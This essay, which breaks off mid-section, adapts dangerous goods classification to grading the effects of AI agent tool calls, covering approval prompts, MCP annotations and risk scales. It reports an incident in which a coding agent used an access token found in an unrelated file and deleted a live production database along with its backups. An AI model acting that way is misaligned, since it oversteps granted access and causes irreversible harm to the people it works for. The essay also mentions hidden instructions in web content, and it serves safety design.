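# Ranking the Combined Hazards of an AI Agent's Action, with Dangerous Goods Classification as the Model

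## Agent actions with several effects, and how dangerous goods are classed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using other software. To delete a file or send an email, the model writes a request that names a function and its arguments (which file, which address), and the surrounding program runs the function and returns the result. Each request is known as a tool call, and a long job may take hundreds. Many products add an approval step before the function runs, in which a person, or increasingly a second program, allows or blocks the request.

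A single forced push can both destroy data and disclose it. A push uploads a programmer's saved changes to a shared code repository, and a forced push also makes the server drop anything in its own copy that the upload lacks. Suppose an agent makes a forced push to a public repository, and the upload includes a file of customer addresses but lacks a colleague's changes. The server drops the colleague's changes and makes the addresses public. These two harms need different remedies. The colleague may have another copy of the changes on a laptop, but restoring a file does nothing about the people who have already read the addresses.

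The person approving such a call may see only the word "write". ChatGPT can connect to outside tools, which OpenAI's documentation, *ChatGPT Developer mode*, divides into read-only tools and "write" actions. A tool counts as a write action unless its supplier has marked it read-only with a tool annotation, and write actions need confirmation by default. The same page warns that a mistaken write action can "destroy, alter, or share data", so the one label covers three kinds of harm. Users can expand the request and read all of it, but they can also tell ChatGPT to remember an approval for the rest of the conversation, and then nobody reads the later calls. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers complained that the "write" badge appeared even on tools they had marked read-only. If they were right, a harmless query carried the same badge as a forced push.

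A label can also be accurate but incomplete. In April 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a credentials problem in a test environment. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and sent the hosting company, Railway, a single instruction, volumeDelete, guessing that it would delete only test data, but the volume held the live database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained that the deletion cascaded to the backups, which then looked unavailable, and that the company later recovered the data. Railway's interface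 did not ask for confirmation. If it had asked someone to approve a "delete", that description would have been accurate but would not have mentioned the live system or the backups.

A fuller label may not help much. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users before running commands or changing files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop looking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one prompt in each coding session with a plainly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

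Those testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts. Still, most of them let the dangerous command through even though it was on the screen. The experiment did not compare labels, so it does not show whether a better label would have made more people notice the danger. It is mildly encouraging that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, though people turn down plans for many reasons besides safety.

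The approver is now often a program. Since August 2026, a classifier has handled approvals by default in Claude Code on the main individual and team plans. In Anthropic's test, it blocked 89% of the commands that the testers faced. A program avoids the fatigue that people get from reading requests, but it still needs a way to match each call to the right rule. Transport regulators have spent decades using labels to determine which rules apply.

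### The nine classes and the packing groups

A drum of solvent can be flammable, toxic and corrosive, and the people who load it, transport it or respond to a crash cannot study its chemistry first. International rules therefore sort dangerous substances and articles into nine hazard classes, several of which have divisions.

| Class | What it covers | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explosives | Fireworks |
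| 2 | Gases: flammable (2.1), non-flammable and non-toxic (2.2), toxic (2.3) | A cylinder of compressed oxygen (2.2) |
| 3 | Flammable liquids | Petrol |
| 4 | Flammable solids (4.1), substances liable to catch fire on their own (4.2), substances that give off flammable gas in water (4.3) | Matches (4.1) |
| 5 | Oxidizing substances, which feed a fire (5.1), and organic peroxides (5.2) | Ammonium nitrate fertiliser (5.1) |
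| 6 | Toxic substances (6.1) and infectious ones (6.2) | Pesticide (6.1) |
| 7 | Radioactive material | Isotopes for hospital scans |
| 8 | Corrosive substances | Battery acid |
| 9 | Miscellaneous dangers | Lithium batteries, dry ice |

The class numbers identify the classes but don't rank them by danger. National wording varies a little. The American list, eCFR's *Hazardous material classes and index to hazard class definitions*, has "poisonous" where the international texts have "toxic". Its first two rows, forbidden materials and forbidden explosives, have no class number.

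Within a class, the packing group gives the degree of danger, with I for high, II for medium and III for low. According to EASA's *Classification* (2025), a set of training slides from the European Union's aviation safety agency, the same material in a different group needs different packaging and has different quantity limits per package. For a flammable liquid, the group depends on its boiling point and its flash point (the lowest temperature at which its vapour briefly ignites). For a toxic substance, it depends on how poisonous the substance is when swallowed, inhaled or touched. Explosives, gases, organic peroxides, infectious substances, radioactive material and articles (manufactured objects as opposed to substances) have no packing groups.

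Each entry in the regulations also has a four-digit UN number. A draft code from Australia's National Transport Commission, which follows the wording of the European road rules, distinguishes four types of entry by how specific they are:

- single entries for one well-defined substance, such as UN 1090, acetone;
- generic entries for a well-defined group, such as UN 1133, adhesives;
- specific n.o.s. entries ("not otherwise specified") for a chemical family, such as UN 1987, alcohols, n.o.s.;
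- general n.o.s. entries that state little beyond the danger, such as UN 1993, flammable liquid, n.o.s.

The consignor, or sender, must use the most specific entry that fits the goods. A substance with a single entry is listed by name, and its classification is already decided. The n.o.s. ("not otherwise specified") entries cover substances that aren't listed by name, so a newly invented solvent can still be classified.

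### From the United Nations to the lorry

The classes and the list come from the UN Model Regulations, which a committee of government experts revises every two years. They are not directly binding. The United Nations' *Recommendations on the Transport of Dangerous Goods*, now in its twenty-fourth revised edition, advises governments and international bodies, which write the advice into rules for each kind of transport. The United Nations' *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2025) traces how the twenty-third edition became law through the sea code of the International Maritime Organization, the air instructions of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the European agreements on road, rail and inland waterways. European Union law then extends the road, rail and waterway agreements to traffic inside each member state.

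These are the main editions at the end of 2026:

| Transport | Rules | In force in December 2026 | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | ADR | 2025 edition | 2027 edition, due on 1 January 2027 |
| Sea | IMDG Code | Amendment 42-24, compulsory since 1 January 2026 | Amendment 43-26, voluntary from 1 January 2027 and compulsory a year later |
| Air | ICAO Technical Instructions | 2025–2026 edition | New edition from 1 January 2027 |

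The United Nations' *Agreement concerning the International Carriage of Dangerous Goods by Road* is usually called ADR. It has 55 contracting parties, and under the procedure in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), the 2027 amendments take effect unless at least five of them objected by the end of September. DNV's *IMO MSC 111*, a summary of the meeting that adopted the new sea amendment, gives the sea dates. ICAO's *Technical Instructions* gives 31 December as the expiry date of the current air edition. Airlines mostly work from a manual that their trade association, IATA, reissues every year. The 67th edition took effect in January 2026 (Serra-Merida, 2025, *New Version of IATA Dangerous Goods Regulations Released*).

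National rules lag behind the UN's by varying amounts. Australia's current code follows the twenty-third UN edition. The United States updated its regulations in 2024 to match the twenty-second, and the National Law Review describes a US regulator's proposal to match the newer air and sea rules. China's national list of dangerous goods dates from 2012 and refers to the sixteenth edition, but it is being revised. The United Nations report acknowledges that these gaps still cause trouble for goods transferred from ship to lorry.

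### What the primary class decides

Some substances belong to more than one class. Zinc dust gives off flammable gas in water and can also catch fire on its own. Compressed oxygen is a non-flammable gas and an oxidizer. The regulations make one hazard primary and the other subsidiary. The usual notation puts the subsidiary hazard in brackets, so zinc dust is 4.3 (4.2) and oxygen is 2.2 (5.1).

Although a label has room for two symbols, the consignor still has to choose one class, because the class determines how people handle the goods as well as what they are warned of. Each entry in ADR's master list gives a name, class, packing group, labels, and packing and carriage provisions. Once the consignor has the right entry, it determines the shipping name on the transport document, the kind of drum, and the placards on the vehicle. If a substance has no named entry, the consignor needs to know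 its class before looking for an entry, because the regulations arrange the n.o.s. (not otherwise specified) entries by class.

The National Transport Commission draft includes a solution of phenol in benzene among its worked examples. Phenol is toxic and benzene is flammable, both in packing group II. Flammability takes precedence, so the solution travels in Class 3 as UN 1992, "flammable liquid, toxic, n.o.s.", which keeps toxicity in the name. If toxicity had taken precedence, the consignor would have used an entry in division 6.1, with the two words in the opposite order, a different UN number and its own packing provisions.

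A single primary class gives a loader one packing instruction to follow. Regulators could instead have required the stricter of every pair of provisions for each combination of hazards, but every mixture would then need its own calculation. Strictness can also be hard to compare. For example, a container that resists acid well may resist fire poorly.

### The route in outline

The consignor reaches the classification in a set order and stops as soon as there is an answer.

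1. Look for a named entry. If the list has one, its classification applies, and a shipment of acetone needs no further work. The entry also covers a mixture of one predominant listed substance with harmless ones, unless the mixture has a different class, packing group or physical state, or would need a different emergency response.
2. Failing that, measure or calculate the substance's properties and compare them with the criteria of every class. If this would cost too much, as it can with some wastes, use the class of the component that presents the major hazard. A substance with only one hazard goes straight to that class.
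3. If there are several hazards, check whether one of them is in the fixed order, the short list (radioactive material and explosives among them) that outranks the ordinary classes.
4. If none is, look up the pair in the precedence table, which gives the winning class and a packing group.
5. Record the remaining hazards as subsidiary, and choose the most specific n.o.s. entry that reflects them all.

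Most shippers need only the early steps. The hazards of every substance with a named entry have already been weighed, so the shipper of a common chemical uses the existing classification.

### Carrying the method over to agents

Applying the ranking rules for dangerous goods to AI agents is an analogy. Transport law does not cover tool calls, and nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply its ranking rules to them. The closest mechanisms in use are tool annotations, which are separate true-or-false labels with no ranking, and classifiers such as Anthropic's, which allow or block a call.

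Five effect classes can serve as counterparts to the hazard classes, though no standard defines them. They are destruction; disclosure; outside commitment, such as placing an order in the user's name; access change, such as granting someone new permissions; and intake of untrusted content, such as opening a web page that may hide instructions meant for the agent. Grades I to III can serve as the packing groups. The forced push then falls under both destruction and disclosure, and someone has to decide which takes precedence.

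The choice of primary effect matters because destruction and disclosure are already treated differently in practice. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its interface so that every deletion can be reversed for 48 hours, which is sensible for destruction but doesn't help with a leak. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. A program can apply both kinds of rule to a call that destroys and discloses data, whereas a drum of chemicals can have only one construction. Where treatments can be combined in this way, the case for a single primary effect is weaker than it is for chemicals. It is stronger where there is room for only one effect, as when a hurried approver reads a single line or the system sends the request to a single reviewer.

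Agent actions also differ from dangerous goods at the first step of the route. Acetone is flammable wherever it is shipped, so one line in a list can settle its class for every consignor. But Anthropic points out that the same push can be routine or a leak depending on its destination, so an entry for "push" in a list of tool calls could not settle its class until someone had checked that destination.

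## Listing and grading the effects of a tool call

An approver has to examine the call itself rather than look up "push" in a list, because whether a push leaks anything depends on its destination. The approver should test the call against every effect class and grade each effect it has before ranking them. An approver who stops at the first effect that comes to mind may classify a forced push as a deletion and never check what the upload contains.

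### Criteria and thresholds in transport

The consignor of an unlisted substance likewise checks it against every hazard class before ranking its hazards. The main property is the flash point for Class 3 and the lethal dose for Division 6.1. If people might swallow the substance, the consignor uses the oral LD50, the single dose (in milligrams per kilogram of body weight) that kills about half of a group of young rats within 14 days.

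The National Transport Commission draft sets these limits:

| Packing group | Class 3, flammable liquids | Division 6.1, oral LD50 |
|---|---|---|
| I (high) | Boils at 35 °C or below, whatever the flash point | 5 mg/kg or less |
| II (medium) | Flash point below 23 °C, boils above 35 °C | Above 5 and up to 50 mg/kg |
| III (low) | Flash point from 23 to 60 °C, boils above 35 °C | Above 50 and up to 300 mg/kg |

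The temperatures are the same in the Government of Canada's *Transportation of Dangerous Goods Regulations* (2001), and the doses are the same in FindLaw's copy of the American rule.

The outer limits, 60 °C and 300 mg/kg, determine whether a substance belongs to the class at all, and they matter as much as the packing groups. Many liquids burn if they get hot enough, and almost anything is poisonous in a large enough dose, so without a cut-off nearly every drum would carry a warning.

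A substance that is toxic by more than one route goes in the packing group for its most hazardous route. On its oral toxicity alone, a substance with an oral LD50 of 100 mg/kg would go in packing group III. If its LD50 through the skin is 40 mg/kg, it goes in group I, because the group I limit for skin contact is 50 mg/kg.

One of the draft's worked examples is an amine (a relative of ammonia) that meets the criteria for Class 3 in packing group II and for Class 8 in packing group I. At this point the consignor has graded each hazard separately but has not yet ranked them.

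### Five effect classes and three grades

The counterpart of dangerous goods classification for tool calls is a list of effect classes with criteria for each grade. The criteria below are illustrative. No committee has agreed on them, and nobody has tested them on real calls.

| Effect class | Grade I (high) | Grade II (medium) | Grade III (low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Nobody can restore what the call removes | Someone can restore it with work or some loss, for example from last night's backup | The user can undo it at once |
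| Disclosure | Confidential data reach the public or an unknown recipient | Confidential data reach a known outsider | Internal information reaches colleagues who have no need of it |
| Outside commitment | The user cannot cancel, or the sum is large | The user can cancel at a cost | The user can cancel free of charge |
| Access change | Strangers can alter things, or anyone gains administrator control | A known outsider gains limited rights | A colleague gains limited rights to one item |
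| Intake of untrusted content | Free text that anyone could have written, such as a public web page | Free text from a known outside party, such as a supplier's manual | Outside data in a fixed format, such as an exchange rate |

Each class needs its own grading criteria. It makes sense to grade destruction by how reversible it is, but a disclosure can't be reversed once someone has read the information. Under that criterion every leak would be grade I, including a routine memo sent to the wrong colleague. The grade of a disclosure therefore depends on how sensitive the data are and who receives them.

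Here too, a call must reach at least grade III in a class to count as having that effect. For example, an agent that deletes its own temporary file does not count as destroying data, because nobody would want the file back.

The list has obvious gaps, such as the lack of a class for physical harm, which an agent that controls a valve or a vehicle would need. The classes also overlap. Giving an outsider the right to open a folder is an access change, and it is also a disclosure if the folder holds confidential files. The approver should list both effects. Overlap causes few problems at this stage, when the aim is to miss nothing, but it will matter when the effects are ranked.

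### What the MCP annotations cover

The tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol schema are the closest thing to a shared vocabulary for these effects. Four of them relate to risk, and each has a default that applies if the supplier leaves it out.

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes (if false, it only adds things) | True |
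| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool may interact with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does (if false, its domain is closed, as with a memory tool) | True |

The destructive and idempotent hints only matter for tools that are not read-only. The defaults describe the worst case, so a client (the program that connects the model to the tools) should assume that an unmarked tool can change or destroy things, do further damage when called again, and reach the outside world.

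*Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, describes the purpose of each hint. A client might skip the confirmation for a read-only tool, show a warning for a destructive one, retry an idempotent one after a failure, and check the output of an open-world one for untrusted content. The protocol's maintainers acknowledge that many suppliers omit the annotations and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. They also stress that the annotations are hints, which a supplier can get wrong.

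Of the five effect classes, destruction has a direct counterpart in destructiveHint, and openWorldHint gives some warning of untrusted content. No hint corresponds to the other three. For example, one tool might send emails, another place orders and a third invite outsiders into a company's workspace. An honest supplier would mark all three as not read-only, not destructive and open-world, so a client with only those values could not tell a possible disclosure from a purchase or an access change.

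Read-only tools can also leak private data. A web search does not modify anything, so its supplier can truthfully mark it read-only, and a client may then run it without asking for approval. But the search terms go to an outside company, and an agent can put a customer's name and diagnosis in them.

The hints also have no degrees of severity, so a tool that empties a recycle bin and a tool that wipes a live database are both marked destructive. Several proposals would add annotations for secrets and sensitive data, which would cover some of the missing kinds of hazard.

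A harder limitation is that the schema puts the annotations in the tool's definition, while a call consists essentially of the tool's name and its arguments. The supplier of a tool that runs any command the agent types therefore has to choose one set of values to cover both listing a folder and erasing a disk. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a discussion group in April 2026, lists as its first open question whether to allow annotations that change from one call to the next.

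### Two risk scales from 2026

Researchers have gone further than true or false. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, graded 6,108 tools from two research collections, UltraTool and Seal-Tools. An agent with thousands of tools available needs a search program to pick out a handful for each task, and the researchers wanted that program to prefer the less dangerous ones. Their scale has five levels:

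1. read-only tools with no side effects or sensitive access;
2. minor reversible actions, or access to personal data that are not sensitive;
3. access to sensitive data, or lasting changes to stored data;
4. irreversible actions, security controls or system-level permissions;
5. large-scale harm, system intrusion or severe loss of privacy.

Three AI systems (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen) graded each tool first. Each system received the tool's name and description and was told to consider the scope of impact, reversibility and data sensitivity, then return a single number. The researchers kept the level if all three systems agreed, took the median if the answers were one level apart, and reviewed the tool themselves if the gap was two levels or more.

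| | UltraTool | Seal-Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 2,032 | 4,076 |
| Same level from all three | 45.7% | 84.4% |
| One level apart | 37.7% | 4.8% |
| Two or more levels apart | 16.6% | 10.8% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.523 | 0.856 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement is good for Seal-Tools and poor for UltraTool. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to UltraTool's more varied tools and vaguer descriptions.

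They then asked a human researcher to grade 150 of the tools without seeing the existing labels. The researcher chose the same level for 60.0% of them and came within one level for 77.3%. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.362 in a version that penalises large gaps more heavily. Someone who graded every tool as level 1 would have matched the labels about as often as the researcher did, because about 62% of all the tools in the two collections have that level.

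The scale also combines different kinds of harm in one number. A tool that reads medical records and a tool that permanently saves a file can both be level 3. The number is not much use to an approver, who needs to know whether to ask about backups or about recipients, though it may be enough for a search program that only has to decide what to offer the agent.

Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, graded calls instead of tools. In this system a small model on the user's own machine proposes each action, and a second program decides whether to run it or pass the step to a larger model. One of the things the second program considers is a risk tier, which depends on how reversible the action is and how much it affects:

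- R0: read-only, such as searching a calendar;
- R1: a reversible change with little impact, such as drafting an email without sending it;
- R2: a change that outsiders can see or that affects money or privacy, such as sending an email to an outsider;
- R3: a destructive action or one that is hard to reverse, such as permanently deleting a file.

The tier depends on both the tool and its arguments. Younesi points out that the same tool can be R0 for a narrow read and R2 or R3 when the arguments widen its reach.

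This is the right unit to grade, but the scale has only one dimension, and a ranking of harms is built into it. Permanent deletion ranks above an email to an outsider, although nobody can recall the email either. A call that did both would be graded R3, and the record would not show the leak. Younesi describes the tiers as research annotations, not a security standard, and the evidence that they help is thin. When the system could consult the larger model equally often, it succeeded 82.7% of the time on 52 test tasks, with or without the risk information. With the information, it made one fewer wrong call at R2 or above.

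### Two calls to the same tool

A tool called share_file might take a file or folder, a recipient and a permission. An agent could use it to let a colleague view the canteen menu, or to let anyone with the link edit a folder named "customers", which contains names and home addresses.

| Effect class | Menu, one colleague, view | Customer folder, anyone with the link, edit |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | None | None |
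| Disclosure | None | I |
| Outside commitment | None | None |
| Access change | III | I |
| Intake of untrusted content | None | None |

The second call has no destruction grade because the call itself deletes nothing. It does let strangers delete the customer records, but that danger comes from the permission, which is why editing rights for strangers are grade I under access change. Similarly, a stranger could plant instructions in the folder, but the agent would take them in only through a later call that opened it.

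Both calls use the same tool, so their MCP annotations are identical. They would also share a level on the five-level scale. Younesi's tiers would probably put the menu call at R1 and the folder call at R2 or R3, but neither R2 nor R3 would show that the folder call has two serious effects.

Even the arguments are not always enough to identify a tool call's effects. The approver can read the recipient and the permission in the request, but can only guess from the name "customers" what the folder contains. The missing fact was more important in the PocketOS deletion, where nothing in the name volumeDelete indicated that the volume held the live database.

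### When a fact is missing

Transport law lets the consignor of a waste whose exact composition is unknown classify it from the available safety and technical data. When the classification is in doubt, the National Transport Commission draft requires the highest danger level. However, a consignor who can show from the known components that the waste does not reach packing group I may put it in group II. This exception does not apply to wastes with certain especially dangerous contents, such as explosives or substances that give off flammable gas in water.

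Canada has similar rules for ordinary goods. If the packing group of a flammable liquid is unknown, the Government of Canada lets the consignor use group I. But a substance must go in group I if published evidence shows that it is toxic and nobody has tested it to find its packing group (J. J. Keller, *2.29 Packing Groups*, 2024).

The same default works for tool calls, provided the approver applies it to one class at a time. If nobody knows whether a backup exists, the call gets grade I for destruction. If nobody knows what a folder contains, sharing it publicly gets grade I for disclosure, but that doubt doesn't justify grading the call as destructive.

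Li and colleagues used a more lenient rule. When their annotators were one level apart, two votes for level 2 outweighed one vote for level 3. The waste rule would have put the tool in level 3, and up to 37.7% of the UltraTool labels could have moved in this way. Their human researcher behaved more like a cautious consignor. In most of the large disagreements with the existing labels, the tool's description was vague about access to personal, financial or health data, and the human chose the higher level.

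A worst-case default only covers the dangers on the list. A client that follows MCP's defaults will treat an unmarked tool as destructive, but MCP has no annotation for disclosing private data, so the defaults never lead the client to assume a leak. This is a practical reason to settle the effect classes before the defaults.

Caution also has drawbacks, which fall on different people in the two fields. A consignor who uses packing group I without testing has to buy stronger packaging, and so has a reason to test. A tool supplier who leaves out an annotation loses very little, while the user gets another prompt. If most calls end up at grade I, approvers will learn to ignore that grade, just as Claude Code's users stopped looking at its permission prompts.

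The search program built by Li and colleagues gives some idea of how much caution can hinder a machine. When the program ranked tools only by relevance, its five suggestions included a suitable one for 66% of the UltraTool tasks that needed a tool of level 3 or above. With all the risk controls switched on, the figure fell to about 40%.

A program can often find the missing fact with little effort. It can check whether a repository is public, count the files a deletion would remove, or look up when the last backup ran. The highest grade should then apply only to what is still unknown.

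### How much depends on context

One objection is that the transport method may depend on a stability that tool calls don't have. A flash point is a property of the liquid, so a laboratory can measure it once, but the effects of a push depend on where it goes, what the upload contains and who can read the repository that day.

But a chemical's hazard class is less fixed than the objection assumes, because it can depend on how the chemical is shipped. A liquid with a flash point of 120 °C is normally outside Class 3, but it falls within Class 3 if the carrier heats it to 120 °C or more for the journey. The Government of Canada puts any liquid in Class 3 if the consignor expects it to reach its flash point at any time during transport.

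Package size can also affect how a powder is classified. Some powders heat up by themselves in air, and a large heap holds the heat better than a small one. A powder is classed as dangerous goods of division 4.2 if a 10-centimetre cube of it catches fire or exceeds 200 °C during 24 hours in an oven at 140 °C. The National Transport Commission draft exempts the same powder from the division in packages of up to 450 litres if a cube passes a milder test at 100 °C.

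Concentration can change the entry as well. The draft lists pure azodi(isobutyronitrile), which manufacturers use to make plastics, under UN 3234, and the carrier has to keep it at or below 40 °C. A water-based paste containing no more than 50% of the chemical falls under UN 3224 and needs no temperature control.

In each case the regulators wrote the relevant condition into the criterion. They could do so because only a few conditions matter and the consignor knows them before the lorry leaves. The same is true of many tool calls, where a condition might be "the repository is public" or "the recipient is outside the company". The grade then applies to the call under those conditions.

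The objection is stronger for measurement. Two laboratories that test the same liquid should get nearly the same flash point, but no instrument measures how sensitive a document is. The UltraTool figures show how much careful graders can disagree. Those graders saw only a general description of each tool, and Li and colleagues did not test whether the graders would have agreed more if they had seen the arguments of a particular call.

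Still, some of the precision in transport comes from convention. Regulators agreed to use rats as a stand-in for people in the LD50 and chose 5 mg/kg as the limit for packing group I, so a consignor gets a clear answer. Designers of agent software could also choose rough measures, such as the number of customer records in an upload or the hours since the last backup. These would capture severity imperfectly, but two approvers looking at the same call would get the same grade.

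A bigger difference is that the facts behind a tool call can change between approval and execution, whereas the contents of a sealed drum usually stay as they were when the consignor tested them. For example, a colleague may make a private repository public, or a backup may fail overnight. An approval that covers the rest of a conversation, which ChatGPT allows, leaves more time for such changes. Immediately before each call, the program that runs it should therefore recheck the facts that determine its grades, and ask for a new approval if a grade has gone up.

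## Deciding which hazards always come first

Transport law ranks only the ordinary hazards by comparing the grades the consignor has given them. The consignor first checks the substance against the fixed order, whose hazards are primary regardless of any others the substance has. For example, an unlisted liquid that bursts into flame on contact with air is assigned to Division 4.2 even if it is also highly corrosive.

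### The European and American lists

ADR lists nine items in order in paragraph 2.1.3.5.3, and the National Transport Commission draft has the same nine. The American version, section 173.2a of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lists ten in the copy published by FindLaw (2025). A separate paragraph there covers materials that do not follow the sequence "because of their unique properties".

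Neither text gives a reason for each hazard's position. The American rule lists hazards in "descending order of hazard", and Guillet (2025) calls the European sequence an order of importance in *How do you classify dangerous goods?*. The reasons in this table are therefore inferences from how each hazard behaves.

| ADR order | Likely reason for the place | Place in the American rule |
|---|---|---|
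| (a) Radioactive material (Class 7) | Radiation can harm people through an intact package | 1st |
| (b) Explosives (Class 1) | A blast leaves no time to respond and can set off other cargo | Separate rule: always Class 1 |
| (c) Gases (Class 2) | The container is under pressure, and a leak spreads at once | 2nd toxic, 3rd flammable, 4th other gases |
| (d) Liquid desensitized explosives (Class 3) | They can explode if the liquid that keeps them safe evaporates | No place of their own |
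| (e) Self-reactive substances and solid desensitized explosives (4.1) | They can decompose violently without air, or explode if they dry out | Self-reactive substances 7th; separate rule for wetted explosives |
| (f) Pyrophoric substances (4.2) | They catch fire within minutes of touching air | 6th |
| (g) Organic peroxides (5.2) | They can decompose violently, and some must stay cool | Separate rule: always 5.2 |
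| (h) Toxic substances in packing group I for inhalation (6.1) | A cloud can kill people well away from the spill | 5th |
| (i) Infectious substances (6.2) | A small escape can start an outbreak | Separate rule: 6.2 unless also Class 7 |

Several places in the fixed order cover only part of a class. Division 4.2 includes powders that slowly heat up in a large heap, but only its pyrophoric substances are in the order. Most poisons in Division 6.1 are also outside it. Radioactive material loses its first place when the amount is small enough for an "excepted package" (uranium hexafluoride has its own rule). A flammable solvent with a trace of radioactive tracer can therefore be shipped as a flammable liquid.

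Infectious substances come last on the ADR list, but they outrank every ordinary hazard. A virus sample in alcohol goes in Division 6.2, even though alcohol is a flammable liquid. The American sequence also covers the hazards below the fixed places. Its eighth item is the ordinary hazards, which are ranked using the precedence table. Combustible liquids, which are harder to ignite than Class 3 liquids, come next, and Class 9 comes last.

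The two lists can put the same substance in different classes. An explosive that is also radioactive goes in Class 7 under ADR and in Class 1 under the American rule. A liquid that ignites in air and gives off a deadly vapour goes in Division 4.2 in Europe and 6.1 in the United States. Few substances fit two of these descriptions, and international shipments can avoid the conflict. American regulations had accepted the sea code's classifications for imports and exports since 1976, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1985), the US government's journal of new rules.

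In the separate American paragraph, one rule puts every explosive in Class 1 and another puts every organic peroxide in Division 5.2. Both rules apply to an organic peroxide that is also an explosive, so the definitions of the two classes are needed to resolve the conflict. ADR instead has a single ranked list, with explosives second and organic peroxides seventh. Under the Government of Canada's rule, if a substance belongs to just one of the listed classes, that class is primary. Among gases, toxic ones outrank flammable ones, which outrank the rest.

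### Corrosives that return to Class 8

The rule that inhalation poisons come first has an exception. A corrosive substance goes in Class 8 instead of Division 6.1 if its dust or mist is toxic enough to reach packing group I for inhalation, but its toxicity when swallowed or touched is only in group III or below.

A corrosive liquid might be in packing group I for the toxicity of its mist when inhaled, and in group III for toxicity through the skin. If its oral LD50 is 200 mg/kg, which is also group III, it belongs in Class 8. If its oral LD50 is 40 mg/kg, which is group II, it belongs in Division 6.1.

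The likely reason is that a corrosive mist damages the lungs as it damages skin, by destroying tissue. Deaths in a rat test count as toxicity, but a carrier who treats the liquid as corrosive already guards against the right kind of injury. If a small swallowed dose also kills, the substance probably also poisons the body in some other way. The exception does not cover vapours, which can form a cloud without the liquid being sprayed.

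The rule had a drafting fault. It assigned a corrosive to Class 8 if its toxicity "through oral ingestion or dermal contact" was only in group III or below. Read literally, it covered a liquid in group III by mouth and group I through the skin, although a note elsewhere in the regulations puts such a liquid in Division 6.1. The UN committee replaced "or" with "and" in December 2024, as ICAO's *Draft Amendments to Part 2 of the Technical Instructions* (2025) records. The European rail rules for 2027, published by the International Rail Transport Committee (CIT), include the same correction.

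The American rule has a similar fault. It puts a corrosive in Division 6.1 if its oral or dermal toxicity is in group I or II, and in Class 8 if either is in group III or below, so a liquid with one toxicity in each range meets both conditions. A correction may take time, because the next update of the American rules was still a proposal in July 2026, according to IHMM's *Global Dangerous Goods Transport Compliance Matrix* (2026), a guide from an American institute for hazardous materials managers.

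### Methyl isocyanate before and after Bhopal

For years the United States had no such place for liquids that are deadly to inhale. On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a tank at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. More than 2,000 people died, by the count at the time. Transport labelling did not cause the leak, but the disaster made people ask how American law classified the chemical on roads and railways.

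Shipments of methyl isocyanate carried a red diamond that marked it as flammable but no warning that it was poisonous, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Warnings on chemical containers don't always tell the full story*. On 19 December the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends changes, objected in a letter to the US transport department. The Federal Register printed the letter in full. By the board's figures, air containing 5 parts per million (ppm) of the chemical killed half of a group of test animals in four hours. The vapour needed at least 53,000 ppm to burn, more than ten thousand times as much.

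The consignors had followed the rules, which required a liquid that was flammable and also met the criteria for "Poison B", the second tier of poisons, to travel as a flammable liquid. This classification affected the container as well as the label, so the law allowed methyl isocyanate to travel in the least protected types of rail tank car, in any quantity. Union Carbide, the only American manufacturer, used double-walled, insulated cars with stainless steel tanks of up to 8,000 gallons, and planned the route of every shipment. The board warned that other chemicals posed similar dangers but had no single careful company controlling their distribution.

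The board traced the old ranking to a system that industry developed and the department inherited in 1967. Its designers relied mainly on experience of past accidents. They considered only people in the immediate area and believed accidents almost always involved a fire.

A National Academy of Sciences report criticised the classification system in 1969, fifteen years before Bhopal, and in 1974 the department proposed to rank extremely toxic liquids above flammable ones. Most comments were hostile. Some commenters said that nobody had shown a need for change, or that freight rates would rise. A better objection was that a liquid could be very poisonous in a laboratory but pose little danger on the road because it hardly evaporated. The department withdrew the new definitions in 1976 to wait for a measure that took evaporation into account. In 1985 it called that decision "unfortunate" because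 of the long delay.

Lee Santman, the head of the department's hazardous materials bureau, defended the existing rules after the board's letter. "Fire is the major killer in transportation, not poisoning," he told The Christian Science Monitor. The newspaper reported that accidents with hazardous cargo had killed an average of 16 people and injured 320 per year over the previous three years, with 100,000 to 250,000 shipments a day.

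### The 1985 rule and the new order

By then the measure that the department had been waiting for existed. The UN committee had considered a Soviet proposal, an American one and a British one. In 1978 it adopted all three, but having three methods confused shippers. In 1982 it settled on a single test with two conditions for packing group I:

- The LC50, the concentration in air that kills half of a group of rats after one hour's exposure, is 1,000 ppm or less.
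- The saturated vapour concentration, the most vapour that the air can hold at 20 °C, is at least ten times the LC50.

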